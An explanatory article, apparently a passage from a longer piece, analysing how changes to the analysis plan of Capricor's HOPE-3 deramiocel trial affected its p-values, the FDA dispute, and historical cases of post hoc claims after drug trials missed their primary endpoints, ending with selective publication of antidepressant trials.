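| Version 2.0, percentage change | 0.26 (2.38%) | 0.08 (3.74%) |
| Version 3.0, percentage change | 0.21 (2.53%) | 0.045 (4.16%) |
| Study report, percentage change | | 0.029 (4.55%) |

With the data as collected, the p-value hardly changes between versions of the analysis. Capricor's switch from points to percentages, the subject of much of FDA's criticism, made almost no difference by itself, and the large changes come from the two patients.

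One of the two patients had a life-threatening allergic reaction during the first infusion of placebo and left the trial. The placebo contained everything in deramiocel except the cells. Under version 1.1, this patient contributes nothing because there were no later scores. Under Capricor's rule, the patient receives the worst result that anyone in the trial had at months three, six, nine and twelve. The other patient finished the trial, and his arm scores improved. Capricor attributed the improvement to a prohibited medicine and removed his data from month six onwards.

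For version 2.0, Young also gives the result with only the first rule applied, which shows how much each patient contributed. The estimated benefit is 2.38% (p = 0.26) with neither change, 3.06% (p = 0.16) with the worst-score rule alone, and 3.74% (p = 0.08) with both, so each patient added about 0.7 percentage points.

Two people out of 106 can have this effect. On the original scale, the two changes raise the benefit by 0.26 points. Across the 52 placebo patients, that is about 14 points in total, which is large but possible for two people on a 42-point scale. Percentages can exaggerate such effects. Losing four points is a 31% decline for a patient who starts at 13, but a 10% decline for one who starts at 39. The worst percentage change in the trial can therefore come from a patient who started with very little function.

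The worst-score rule is defensible in general, as a composite strategy of the kind described in EMA's addendum. FDA objects that a boy who reacts badly to a placebo would be expected to go on declining like other placebo patients, which is true if the question is what deramiocel does to muscle. The stronger objection is that the rule affected only placebo patients. Three patients on deramiocel also left, but their recorded reason was withdrawal of consent, so Capricor's analysis treated their missing scores as missing at random. According to Young, two of the three had side effects before withdrawing, one intermittent palpitations and the other nausea. If the clinics had recorded side effects as the reason, both would also have received the worst score, and by the same rough arithmetic most of the gain from the two placebo patients would have disappeared.

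The last step, from 0.045 to 0.029, came from adding a term to the model for "slow progressors", patients whose mutations or level of arm function predict a slow decline. HOPE-3 happened to have five of them on placebo and only one on deramiocel. Slow progressors make their group look better, so it is reasonable to want to adjust for them. But Capricor kept the term even though its own plan required dropping any category with fewer than two patients in a group.

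Deramiocel could still work. Capricor had designed the trial to detect a benefit of 1.5 points, which is within FDA's confidence interval, whose upper limit is 1.77. Patients' results also varied more than Capricor had expected. The company had assumed a standard deviation of 1.71 points, but the width of FDA's interval implies one closer to 2.9. With that much variation, the trial had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a 1.5-point benefit even with 106 patients, whereas Capricor had planned for a 90% chance with 68.

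### The heart results

The ejection fraction result depended on the choice of method as well as on the two patients. The p-values are nominal because formal testing ended when the primary endpoint failed.

| Plan and endpoint | All data as collected | Two placebo patients' data changed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, change in ejection fraction | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Version 2.0, change in ejection fraction | 0.77 | 0.57 |
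| Version 3.0, rank of the change | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Study report, rank of the change | | 0.041 |

Under version 1.1, ejection fraction fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.95 percentage points on deramiocel and 0.91 on placebo. Version 3.0 replaced these changes with ranks. The statistician numbers the patients from the largest fall to the largest rise, then compares the groups' average ranks after adjustment. Ranking limits the influence of a few extreme values, which is a good reason to use it in a small trial. But the result, a benefit of 11.65 places, is hard for a cardiologist to interpret. Capricor's *Deramiocel Sponsor Briefing Document* (2026) converts it to about 2.4 percentage points.

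The ranking method also needs usable scans from both the start and month twelve, and 23 of the 106 randomised patients (22%) didn't have both. FDA calls excluding them a violation of the intention-to-treat principle. The figure somewhat overstates the effect of Capricor's switch to ranks, which removed six patients. The other 17 were also missing from FDA's own analysis under version 1.1, which included 89 patients.

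Those six mattered, however, because the new method dropped a placebo patient who was doing well and three treated patients who were doing badly. Version 1.1 would have used their month-six scans. The one placebo patient had gained almost ten percentage points by month six. Of the five on deramiocel, one had lost 15 points, two had lost about five each, and the other two had changed by less than three.

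Capricor's explanation for the missing scans raises another problem. Its readers rechecked image quality whenever a patient's ejection fraction had changed by more than nine points over the year. This applied to sixteen patients, six of whom were excluded from the analysis as a result. The readers didn't know which treatment each patient was on, so they could not have deliberately favoured deramiocel. But because scans showing large changes got an extra check, exclusion depended partly on the outcome.

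Capricor's table of missing scans also gives two explanations for the same eight patients, who had a usable first scan but none at month twelve. It lists eight image-quality failures and then, apparently for the same patients, six missed assessments and two withdrawals of consent. Seven of the eight were on deramiocel. A reviewer would need the imaging records to find out why the scans were missing.

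The scan readings also fell short of the imaging protocol, which called for two independent readers and an adjudicator. Because of a fault in transferring images, the second reader gave complete results for only 62 patients, and Capricor used the first reader's figures throughout. Where both had read the scans, they differed by about three percentage points on average, and in one case by more than twelve. Random disagreement of that size partly averages out over 40 patients per group, so an effect of two or three points could still be detected, but less easily.

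The p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.041 when Capricor added an interaction between age and baseline ejection fraction that was not in version 3.0. FDA's statisticians found that the result was no longer significant when they added the factors used in the randomisation. According to FDA, the model in version 1.1 also left out one of those factors, the patient's initial level of arm function. Capricor's own document is fairly candid, describing the heart effect as modest and "reaching nominal significance only under certain rank-based models". It also contains the kind of slip that a rerun catches. One passage gives an odds ratio of 1.99 with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 4.77 and a p-value just under 0.05. An interval that includes 1 is inconsistent with a p-value below 0.05, and the accompanying table gives a different odds ratio and interval.

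In FDA's analysis under version 1.1, function at the elbow alone was better on deramiocel, by 0.69 points with a nominal p-value of 0.048. But another secondary result favored placebo. The heart's main chamber became larger on deramiocel relative to placebo, with a nominal p-value of 0.02, and enlargement is a sign that the disease is getting worse. With this many endpoints, one result in each direction is unsurprising.

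### Capricor's reply

Capricor maintains that HOPE-3 met its prespecified primary endpoint. It finalised version 3.0 of the plan before it locked the database and unblinded the trial, and says that the people who made the changes had no access to treatment assignments. FDA had received versions 1.7 and 2.0 and made no further comment on either. Capricor argues that the plan kept changing because the trial's regulatory purpose did, partly on FDA's advice.

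The last point has some merit. After FDA refused the first application in July 2025, Capricor rewrote the protocol to make heart function the primary endpoint. FDA disagreed because the trial was already under way, and Capricor changed it back. Version 2.0 followed from that meeting, but nobody there had asked for percentages. FDA adds that Capricor did not ask for comments when it sent version 2.0, had not adopted some of FDA's earlier comments, and did not submit version 3.0 before the application.

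Capricor's scientific case for percentages is that patients entered with scores from about 13 to 40, and one point means more to someone who has few left. It also says that blinded data showed more variable changes among patients with higher starting scores, which violates an assumption of the original model. FDA's statisticians checked that assumption and found no violation. Capricor compared the raw changes across three bands of starting score, while FDA examined the residuals, which are what was left over after fitting a model that already adjusts for starting score. Both findings can be true, but FDA's is more relevant because the model's assumption concerns the residuals.

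Capricor explains its use of ranks by pointing to its earlier trial, HOPE-2, where it switched to ranks after unblinding and FDA rejected the result. This time it wanted to write the method into the plan before unblinding. That was sensible, but HOPE-2 had finished in March 2020, and Capricor added ranks to the HOPE-3 plan only one day before unblinding.

Capricor's strongest-looking evidence is a table of results for arm function under three versions of the plan. The benefit is 1.08 to 1.14 points in the rows that use points and 4.55% to 4.85% in the rows that use percentages. Capricor takes this as proof that the result doesn't depend on the choice of analysis. But according to a footnote, all the rows use version 3.0's way of grouping clinics and defining slow progressors, and differ only in the structure of the model. According to Young, Capricor also removed the second placebo patient's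 data when it ran versions 1.7 and 2.0, although the rule for doing so was first introduced in version 3.0. The rows agree partly because they share the choices that FDA had found to matter most.

Capricor also cites the second of the trial's two cohorts, 45 patients who received deramiocel or placebo after production moved from Los Angeles to San Diego. It reports a benefit of 3.26 points in this cohort, with a p-value of 0.0007. Under version 1.1, FDA found a benefit of 1.75 points in the same cohort, with a p-value of 0.092, and no benefit in the 61 patients of the first cohort. Part of the gap between 3.26 and 1.75 probably comes from the placebo patient with the allergic reaction. FDA's analysis includes all 61 patients in the first cohort, so this patient must have been in the second, where one worst-possible result among 21 placebo patients affects the estimate far more than it does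 among 52. FDA also considers the product from the two factories equivalent, so there is no obvious reason for it to work in only one cohort.

Whether version 3.0 was meaningfully prespecified depends on how well the blinding worked. FDA may have understated its case by stressing allergic reactions, because headaches were a far stronger clue to which treatment a patient had received. Young's safety table lists treatment-related headaches in 32 of 53 patients on deramiocel and 2 of 52 on placebo. Guessing deramiocel for every patient with such a headache and placebo for everyone else would have been correct for 82 of 105 patients.

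In July FDA described this kind of inference as a risk but did not allege that anyone had made it. It had a more concrete concern about who wrote the later plans. The trial's blinding plan called for a blinded team at an outside firm, Pentara, to write the analysis plan, but Capricor wrote versions 2.0 and 3.0 itself. The inspectors preliminarily found that Capricor had moved the statistical work in-house in October 2023.

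Young also records an earlier change that raises the same question. In version 1.7, Capricor lowered the threshold for declaring the trial futile from −1.67 to −1.75, one day before the futility assessment. The slide gives the outcome only as "≥-1.74". A result of exactly −1.74 would have failed the old threshold and passed the new one, but the entry is too brief to establish that this happened. The two sides also disagree about who assessed futility. Capricor describes a closed session of the data monitoring committee, while according to the slide, Capricor made the determination and the committee saw no interim results.

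### FDA's own choices

FDA made analytical choices too, and a fair reader would test them in the same way. Version 1.1 is dated 27 days after the first patient's first visit, so strictly speaking it was written after the trial began. This is harmless because the first follow-up scores were not due until month three, so nobody could yet have known anything about the drug's effect.

FDA also added a term for cohort to version 1.1 before using it. Capricor had randomised the two cohorts separately, after version 1.1 was written, and analyses normally adjust for such a division. The added term seems to have made little difference. In the elbow analysis, for example, the p-value is 0.048 with the term and 0.046 without it.

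Another departure is less well explained. FDA says version 1.1 limited the main analysis to patients who started between levels 2 and 5 on a separate seven-level scale of arm function. Four of the randomised patients were at level 6, which leaves at most 102, but FDA analysed 104. FDA found a benefit of 0.92 points (p = 0.11) for everyone except the slow progressors, which suggests that a narrower population wouldn't have made the trial succeed.

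FDA's account of the worst-score rule is also misleading in places. The briefing document presents the rule as a change made in version 3.0, but its own timeline puts it in version 1.7, from December 2023, eighteen months before the last visit. At that date the rule was, if anything, more likely to hurt Capricor, because deramiocel causes more reactions than placebo. The rule for prohibited medicines was new in version 3.0, and by treating the two together, FDA made the worst-score rule look later than it was. For the same reason, the briefing document's row for version 2.0 wrongly gives 0.08. The analysis that version 2.0 prescribes gives 0.16, the figure in the slides.

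Rao calls going back to version 1.1 "draconian and overly conservative" for a rare and devastating disease. Version 1.7 is arguably the better standard for comparison, since FDA had commented on earlier versions and it dates from a year and a half before the trial ended. FDA left version 1.7 out of the briefing document's comparison and gave results for it only in the slides.

Young reports p-values of 0.69 from FDA's analysis and 0.052 from Capricor's, both under version 1.7 of the plan and from the same data set. That version's model estimates a separate treatment effect for slow progressors, only one of whom was on deramiocel. FDA combined that very uncertain estimate with the estimate for everyone else, while Capricor reported the effect in the other patients alone. FDA's figures imply more than twice as much uncertainty as under version 1.1, so the 0.69 mostly reflects a single patient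 and is poor evidence against the drug. Capricor's 0.052 is more informative about the typical patient, but it depends on removing the second placebo patient's data under a rule that did not yet exist.

Even so, the choice between these versions did not decide the outcome. No version dated before the last visit gives a p-value below 0.05, whichever side runs the analysis. This holds for version 1.1 even with both of Capricor's rules for the placebo patients. Capricor gets 0.022 from version 2.0, but only by including slow-progressor terms that the plan's own criteria excluded and by again applying the later rule on prohibited medicines.

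### The vote, the refusal and the dispute

When the advisory committee met on 29 July 2026, Smpokou (2026), in *Introductory Remarks*, asked members whether there was substantial evidence that deramiocel was effective for cardiomyopathy, the heart disease, in patients with Duchenne. They voted 9 to 3 that there was not. Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, called the meeting contentious. Rao reports that members were troubled by the "fragility" of the data, meaning that statistical significance seemed to depend on how Capricor handled the data from a few patients.

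The committee voted only on heart disease, because that was the use Capricor had applied for. It discussed arm function, the trial's primary endpoint, without voting on it. The trial did not require patients to have cardiomyopathy. Capricor had stronger evidence on arm function. According to secwatch.observer's *FDA extends Capricor's Deramiocel PDUFA target date to Nov 22, 2026* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, it then amended its application to seek an indication centred on arm function and added 24 months of data from the open-label extension. FDA accepted the amendment and moved its decision date from 22 August to 22 November. The extension data could add little on the disputed point, because the extension had no blinding and arm scores depend partly on effort.

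*Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reports that FDA refused the application a second time around November 20. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that FDA, in an unusual public statement, accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised the findings. This is a more serious charge than anything in the July documents. Writing an analysis plan in-house when the blinding plan assigns it to an outside firm is a breach of procedure, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone looked at the treatment assignments or altered a record.

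The statistical case against approval does not depend on the accusation that someone broke the blind, because the result under version 1.1 is the same either way. But if the violations affected the patient records, FDA's reanalysis would also be in doubt, because it used those records. Capricor rejects FDA's account of the refusal. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reported on 2 December that Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, intends to pursue every available path for deramiocel.

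## Judging claims made after the results are known

When a trial misses its primary endpoint, the sponsor still has all the other data, which usually contain something encouraging. Perhaps fewer patients died, or the drug seemed to help people with milder disease. A claim based on such a finding is post hoc, meaning that someone chose the endpoint, subgroup or method after the results could be known. FDA reviewers usually treat it as an idea for the next trial. *Design of Clinical Trials*, a set of FDA training slides (Temple, 2019), urges "great care" with unplanned analyses, though FDA is somewhat more willing to look at them when the trial has succeeded on its primary endpoint.

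### What choosing afterwards does to a p-value

Suppose again that the skin-disease trial has missed its primary endpoint, and the sponsor claims instead that the drug reduced itch, with a two-sided p-value of 0.004. A useless drug would show a benefit at least that large 0.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for the other claims the sponsor could have made, such as better sleep, less itch in women or less itch at week eight.

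The table shows how much this matters, assuming one in five such drugs works, a working drug produces a result this good half the time, and the possible claims are independent.

| Claims the sponsor could have made | Chance that a useless drug supplies one this good | Probability that this drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 94% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 76% |
| 100 | 18% | 41% |

The itch data are the same in every row. Even in the last row the probability has doubled from 20% to 41%, so the finding is worth something. It could justify paying for another trial, but hardly for selling the drug. (The failed primary endpoint, which the table ignores, should pull all these figures down.)

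The reviewer has to estimate the number in the first column from the endpoints, subgroups and visits that the trial recorded. A sponsor reports the claims it made but seldom lists those it would have made if the data had come out differently.

Temple's slides use a 1980 exercise to show that subgroups alone can produce an apparent effect. Kerry Lee and colleagues randomly divided 1,073 heart patients into groups A and B and treated the two groups no differently. Among the 397 patients with disease in three coronary arteries and an abnormally contracting heart, survival differed between A and B with a p-value below 0.025.

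Choices about which patients to count can do the same damage, and correcting for multiplicity does not repair it. In the Anturane Reinfarction Trial of the late 1970s, investigators compared sulfinpyrazone with placebo in patients who had had a heart attack, and reported fewer sudden deaths on the drug. They had excluded eight deaths on the drug and one on placebo, saying that the patients were ineligible or had not taken their pills properly. According to Temple, they had also labelled deaths "sudden" in the placebo group but given similar deaths in the drug group other labels.

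Picking the best result after the fact favors results that chance has exaggerated, so a large effect is less reassuring than it seems. In the skin trial, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. If the drug did nothing and the sponsor picked the best of 20 independent comparisons of that precision, the apparent benefit would average about 13 points. A large effect is more convincing in a large trial, where chance produces smaller differences.

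When a claim is made after the results are known, a reviewer wants to know whether anyone had reason to expect the effect beforehand, whether other trials show it too, and whether a new trial is feasible. If a new trial is feasible, the reviewer can ask for one. The decision is harder when patients are dying and the trial would take years.

### Carvedilol: fewer deaths in trials of something else

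Carvedilol is a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. SmithKline Beecham tested it for heart failure in four American trials. Three had functional primary endpoints, chiefly how much exercise patients could manage, and none of the three met its endpoint. The fourth trial, in patients with mild heart failure, measured whether the disease progressed, and it met its primary endpoint.

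Milton Packer and colleagues then pooled the deaths from all four trials in *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996). Of 696 patients on carvedilol, 3.2% had died, compared with 7.8% of 398 on placebo. The risk of death was 65% lower on carvedilol (95% confidence interval, 39% to 80%). The board monitoring the trials had recommended stopping them early because of the difference in deaths. None of the individual trials was large enough to assess mortality, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Carvedilol on Morbidity and Mortality* (2010).

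FDA's advisory committee voted 4 to 2 against carvedilol in May 1996. According to The Pharma Letter's *SB Fails To Get CHF Backing For Carvedilol* (1996), members wanted confirmation of the one trial that had shown slower progression. Lemuel Moyé, a biostatistician on the committee, debated this point with Packer in letters published as *Carvedilol in patients with chronic heart failure* (Moyé, Abernethy and colleagues, 1996). Three years later, Moyé and another biostatistician, Lloyd Fisher, jointly described the background in *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moyé, 1999), then took opposite sides in separate papers.

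Moyé held to the rule that when a trial's primary endpoint fails, its other claims fail too, because the exercise endpoints had used up all the allowed false-positive risk. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* retells the argument and concludes that the mortality finding was "highly likely" to be false. That doesn't follow from the rule, which limits how often such claims are wrong. The probability that this one is wrong depends on the strength of the data and on what else is known.

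Fisher accepted the usual rule as a default but argued for an exception. Investigators watch for deaths in every heart failure trial, whatever endpoint the protocol names, because death matters so much, so nobody had to search for this result. The result was also strong. A simple comparison of 22 deaths with 31 gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 80 tests.

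One reader of Sensible Medicine rejects any budget, arguing that evidence against a second suspect is no weaker because the police first looked at someone else. This is fair if the police had a separate reason to look at the second suspect. If they found him by checking a smudged fingerprint against a million people, the match is much weaker evidence. Deaths in a heart failure trial are closer to the case where the police had a separate reason, so Fisher has the stronger argument on carvedilol, though Moyé's rule is safer for most claims.

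Writing the exception down in advance would partly reconcile the two positions. Suppose FDA always allowed a claim of fewer deaths among all randomised patients if the p-value was below 0.001, whatever happened to the primary endpoint. The chance of a false claim would rise from 5% to at most 5.1%, and carvedilol would have qualified, although a rule devised with carvedilol in mind is itself post hoc. Huque and Röhmel (2010), in *Multiplicity Problems in Clinical Trials*, describe a more elaborate version by Li and Mehrotra, in which the threshold for the alternative endpoint becomes stricter as the primary result becomes weaker. They add that how it behaves when the endpoints are correlated needs further research.

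When the committee met again in February 1997, it had new data from a trial in Australia and New Zealand that had followed 415 patients for an average of 19 months. *More News on Carvedilol* reports that the trial showed no improvement in exercise or clinical status, which matched the American results. There were 20 deaths on carvedilol and 26 on placebo, too few to be conclusive, but deaths and hospital admissions combined were clearly less frequent on the drug. The committee voted 8 to 2 in favour, according to BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997), and FDA approved carvedilol for mild or moderate heart failure in May.

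The approval made a placebo trial in the same patients hard to justify, so the confirming trial, COPERNICUS, enrolled people with severe heart failure. *Effect of carvedilol on survival in severe chronic heart failure* (2001) reports that the investigators randomised 2,289 patients, this time with death as the primary endpoint. There were 130 deaths on carvedilol and 190 on placebo, a reduction of 35%, and the trial stopped early. Large trials of two other beta blockers, bisoprolol and metoprolol, also found reductions of about a third. The 1996 claim was true, but the benefit was probably closer to half the size first reported.

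The same issue arose again in CAPRICORN, a trial of carvedilol after heart attacks. Partway through, the investigators replaced death as the sole primary endpoint and allotted it only a small share of the permitted false-positive risk. Deaths fell by 23%, with a p-value of 0.03, which would have been a success under the original plan but was a failure under the new one. FDA's advisers concluded that other carvedilol trials and experience with similar drugs supported the mortality claim, and FDA allowed it. Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* points out that the label doesn't mention the missed threshold, which the article gives as 0.004.

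### Two subgroups that did not hold up

In the PRAISE trial, investigators tested amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure and angina, in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. The primary endpoint, death or a hospital stay for a major cardiovascular event, occurred in 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% on placebo (p = 0.31). But among the 421 patients whose heart failure did not come from narrowed coronary arteries, amlodipine reduced deaths by 46% (p < 0.001).

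This was about as credible as a subgroup finding gets, because the investigators had separated the two types of patient before randomisation rather than looking for a way to divide them afterwards. But the finding was medically implausible. Angina comes from narrowed coronary arteries, so one would have expected an angina drug to help the other group, if either.

The investigators then rightly ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, with 1,654 patients of the type that had seemed to benefit. There were 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on placebo. The whole effect had apparently been luck. Luck on that scale is rare in any one trial, but cardiologists had run hundreds, and people remember and follow up the ones with startling results.

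InterMune's subgroup was much less respectable. The company tested Actimmune, a form of interferon, in 330 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The primary endpoint was time to disease progression or death, which the drug did not significantly delay. Of the 162 patients on Actimmune, 16 died, compared with 28 of 168 on placebo (p = 0.08). After unblinding, InterMune looked at patients with mild to moderate disease, which it defined as a lung capacity of at least 55% of normal. In that subgroup, 6 of 126 patients on the drug had died, compared with 21 of 128 on placebo (p = 0.004).

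It is always worth checking what happened to the patients a subgroup leaves out. Of the remaining patients, 10 of 36 on Actimmune died, compared with 7 of 40 on placebo. Anyone who believes that the drug saved the milder patients has to consider that it may have killed some of the sicker ones, or accept that chance can produce differences of this size.

In August 2002 InterMune issued a press release saying that the trial's data demonstrated a survival benefit, with 70% fewer deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. The figures were correct, and the release mentioned further down that the trial had missed its primary endpoint. It did not disclose that InterMune had chosen the subgroup after the results were known. FDA staff had already told the company that the data would not support approval.

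The larger trial, INSPIRE, enrolled 826 patients with mild to moderate disease. InterMune stopped it in 2007 because the drug was not working. By then, 15% of the patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 13% of those on placebo. In 2009 a jury convicted Scott Harkonen, InterMune's former chief executive, of wire fraud over the press release but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. He received probation, with six months of home confinement and a $20,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021.

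Some epidemiologists defended Harkonen, arguing that scientists often draw conclusions from unplanned analyses and that a court should not use a statistical convention to separate opinion from fraud. They have a point about the word "demonstrate", which scientists use loosely. It is harder to defend leaving out when InterMune had chosen the subgroup, because readers had no way to discount the p-value without knowing that.

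Sensible Medicine mentions vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, as a surprising result that a second trial did not confirm. The first trial had 477 patients and the second had 3,833. The table lists vesnarinone with the other three.

| Drug | Reduction in deaths first reported | p-value | Larger later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol | 65% | below 0.001 | 35% fewer deaths |
| Amlodipine (subgroup) | 46% | below 0.001 | no benefit |
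| Actimmune (subgroup) | 70% | 0.004 | no benefit |
| Vesnarinone | 62% | 0.002 | more deaths: 22.9%, against 18.9% on placebo |

These four cases can't show how often post hoc claims fail, and a commenter on Sensible Medicine complained that the amlodipine and vesnarinone pairs looked cherry-picked. But neither the size of the effect nor the p-value would have picked out the one true claim, which was carvedilol's. Its advantages were that the finding covered everyone who had been randomised and that beta blockers were already known to prevent deaths after heart attacks.

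### Aducanumab: choosing between two trials

Biogen's aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. The primary endpoint was the change over 78 weeks on an 18-point dementia scale. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility because an interim analysis had predicted that they would fail. The prediction was based on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both trials. In October, after more data came in from patient visits before the stop, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

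Patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo in EMERGE (p = 0.012), but by 0.03 points more in ENGAGE (p = 0.83). Both results are for the planned endpoint, but the decision to rely on EMERGE and explain away ENGAGE was made after the results were known.

Biogen's explanation was that it had raised the dose for some patients partway through, and that fewer ENGAGE patients got the full amount because that trial had recruited earlier. This is reasonable, but patients on the low dose in ENGAGE did slightly better than those on the high dose, which counts against an explanation based on too little drug. Chance is a simpler explanation. The difference between the two high-dose results has a p-value of about 0.05. Averaging them gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.09, while most estimates of the smallest change that matters to a patient are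 around one point or more.

Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, found the evidence too contradictory to establish an effect and wanted another trial. Scans also showed brain swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose and 3% on placebo, so many patients could have guessed their treatment, as in HOPE-3. FDA's clinical reviewers disagreed with Massie. According to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*, they considered EMERGE the primary evidence of effectiveness even though ENGAGE had failed.

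In November 2020 FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable, given all the data, to treat EMERGE that way. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. FDA's reviewers then tried to rebut the committee. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* notes that the reviewers took the unusual step of supporting their case with data from two unapproved drugs, donanemab and BAN2401.

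FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a sponsor rely on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and confirm the benefit later. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid, which HCPLive reports had been an exploratory measure in the trials. FDA had not asked the committee about approval on that basis. In effect, the agency changed the endpoint after seeing the results, a practice its reviewers object to in sponsors.

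Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022. In January 2024 the company abandoned the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody will learn whether aducanumab slows the disease, though it may well do so a little. BAN2401, now called lecanemab, also clears amyloid, and in a trial of 1,795 patients it slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale, with a p-value below 0.001. This evidence makes the EMERGE result more believable than it was in 2020, but a reviewer at that time could not have used it.

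### How often FDA approves a drug after a miss

Aducanumab prompted James Johnston and colleagues to count such approvals. They examined 210 new drug applications that FDA approved from 2018 to 2021. For 21 of them, or 10%, at least one pivotal trial had missed a primary endpoint. Craven (2023) summarises the reasons that FDA gave, some drugs having more than one:

- another pivotal trial had succeeded (13 drugs);
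- secondary or exploratory endpoints were positive (10 drugs);
- a post hoc analysis was favourable (7 drugs).

The 10% figure is less worrying than it sounds. A drug with one successful trial and one failed trial may simply have been unlucky in the second, since a trial with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. Only four of the drugs were approved on the basis of a single pivotal trial that missed all its primary endpoints. These four treat two childhood or blood cancers, a rare sarcoma and Fabry disease, an inherited disorder. Johnston and colleagues could not see applications that FDA had refused or sponsors had withdrawn, so they could not measure how often a missed endpoint leads to refusal.

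Regulators elsewhere do the same. *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials* reports that 7 of 165 cancer approvals in Japan followed trials that had missed a primary endpoint of overall survival. The Japanese agency relied on other endpoints, such as the time before the cancer grew, and checked that there was no clear trend towards earlier death. It restricted the label for four of the seven, for instance to the patients most likely to benefit.

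The case for flexibility is strongest in grave diseases with few patients. Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose half the drugs tested work. If trials have 90% power, about 9% of the drugs that fail their trials actually work, but at 60% power the figure is 29%. Refusing all of these working drugs would be a serious loss to people who have no other treatment and may not live to see another trial. FDA's neurology reviewers clearly consider this. *Use of Clinical Outcome Assessments in New Drug Approvals* covers 14 neurology drugs approved from 2017 to 2021 and reports that reviewers noted an unmet need for ten of them.

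FDA's review of Entresto, a heart failure drug, shows flexibility used well. The agency had already approved the drug for patients whose hearts pump weakly. In PARAGON-HF, a trial of 4,822 patients whose hearts pump more normally, Entresto narrowly missed the primary endpoint, with a p-value of 0.06. The trial's doctors had reported more hospital stays for heart failure than a blinded panel had confirmed. Counting every reported stay gave a 16% reduction in events and a p-value of 0.01, according to MDedge. That analysis was post hoc, but it changed the result only slightly, and a large earlier trial in a related condition had also favored the drug. The advisory committee voted 12 to 1 that the evidence could support wider use. Pink Sheet's *Tale Of Two Adcomms* contrasts this meeting with the one on aducanumab a month earlier and credits FDA with presenting the data more even-handedly.

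Critics reply that when flexibility goes wrong, patients suffer side effects, lose money and miss treatments they might have tried instead. FDA also used this flexibility outside desperate cases. The 21 drugs listed by Medical Xpress (2023) included three for influenza and other infections and three psychiatric drugs, for conditions such as attention deficit disorder. FDA required or requested a later study of the missed endpoint, or a related endpoint, for only seven of the 21.

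Follow-up has been weak even where FDA has asked for it. A 2021 review by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American group that assesses the value of medicines, found that sponsors risked little by not running their confirmatory trials, according to the BMJ. FDA has since been somewhat tougher. BioSpace's *6 Drugs Approved Despite Failed Trials or Minimal Data* reports that in 2023 FDA withdrew approval of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, and Takeda pulled a lung cancer drug after a failed confirmatory trial. Makena's confirmatory trial had failed about four years earlier.

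When a drug misses its primary endpoint in one pivotal trial, the FDA's most common reason for approving it anyway is success in another. Narayan and colleagues found that most novel drugs are now approved on a single trial, so this reason is also becoming less available. A sponsor whose only trial misses its primary endpoint can argue only from secondary endpoints and post hoc analyses, the kind of evidence that failed for amlodipine and Actimmune.

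## How often review changes the conclusion, and what it costs

The carvedilol, Actimmune and HOPE-3 cases are poor evidence of how often statistical review matters, because people write about the applications in which it mattered most. Several research groups have counted results across many trials, but their studies seldom isolate what FDA's reviewers contribute, because the agency also benefits from sponsors fixing their plans in advance, from seeing all the data, and from being able to refuse the drug.

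### Antidepressants in FDA's files and in journals

A sponsor seeking approval must report all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials to the FDA, including the failures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants as a complete list of trials and looked for the matching journal articles. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated this comparison for four newer antidepressants. The average effects in the table are differences between drug and placebo, in standard deviations.

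| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (patients) | 74 (12,564) | 30 (13,747) |
| Failed trials that journals reported as failures | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect in FDA's reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly all the successful trials were published in journals as successes. A doctor who relied on the articles would have overestimated the effect of the older drugs by about a third and that of the newer ones by about a fifth.

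Missing trials were the most common problem. The sponsors of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, ran seven trials, of which two succeeded. Only those two were published in journals, where the average effect was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in FDA's reviews. Three of the five missing trials may have failed because they tested only doses of 20 mg or less; both successful trials used 40 mg. But readers can't weigh that explanation without knowing that the trials exist. Two successes are also weaker evidence when they come from seven trials rather than two. A useless drug would pass both of two trials about one time in 1,600, but it would pass at least two of seven about one time in 80.

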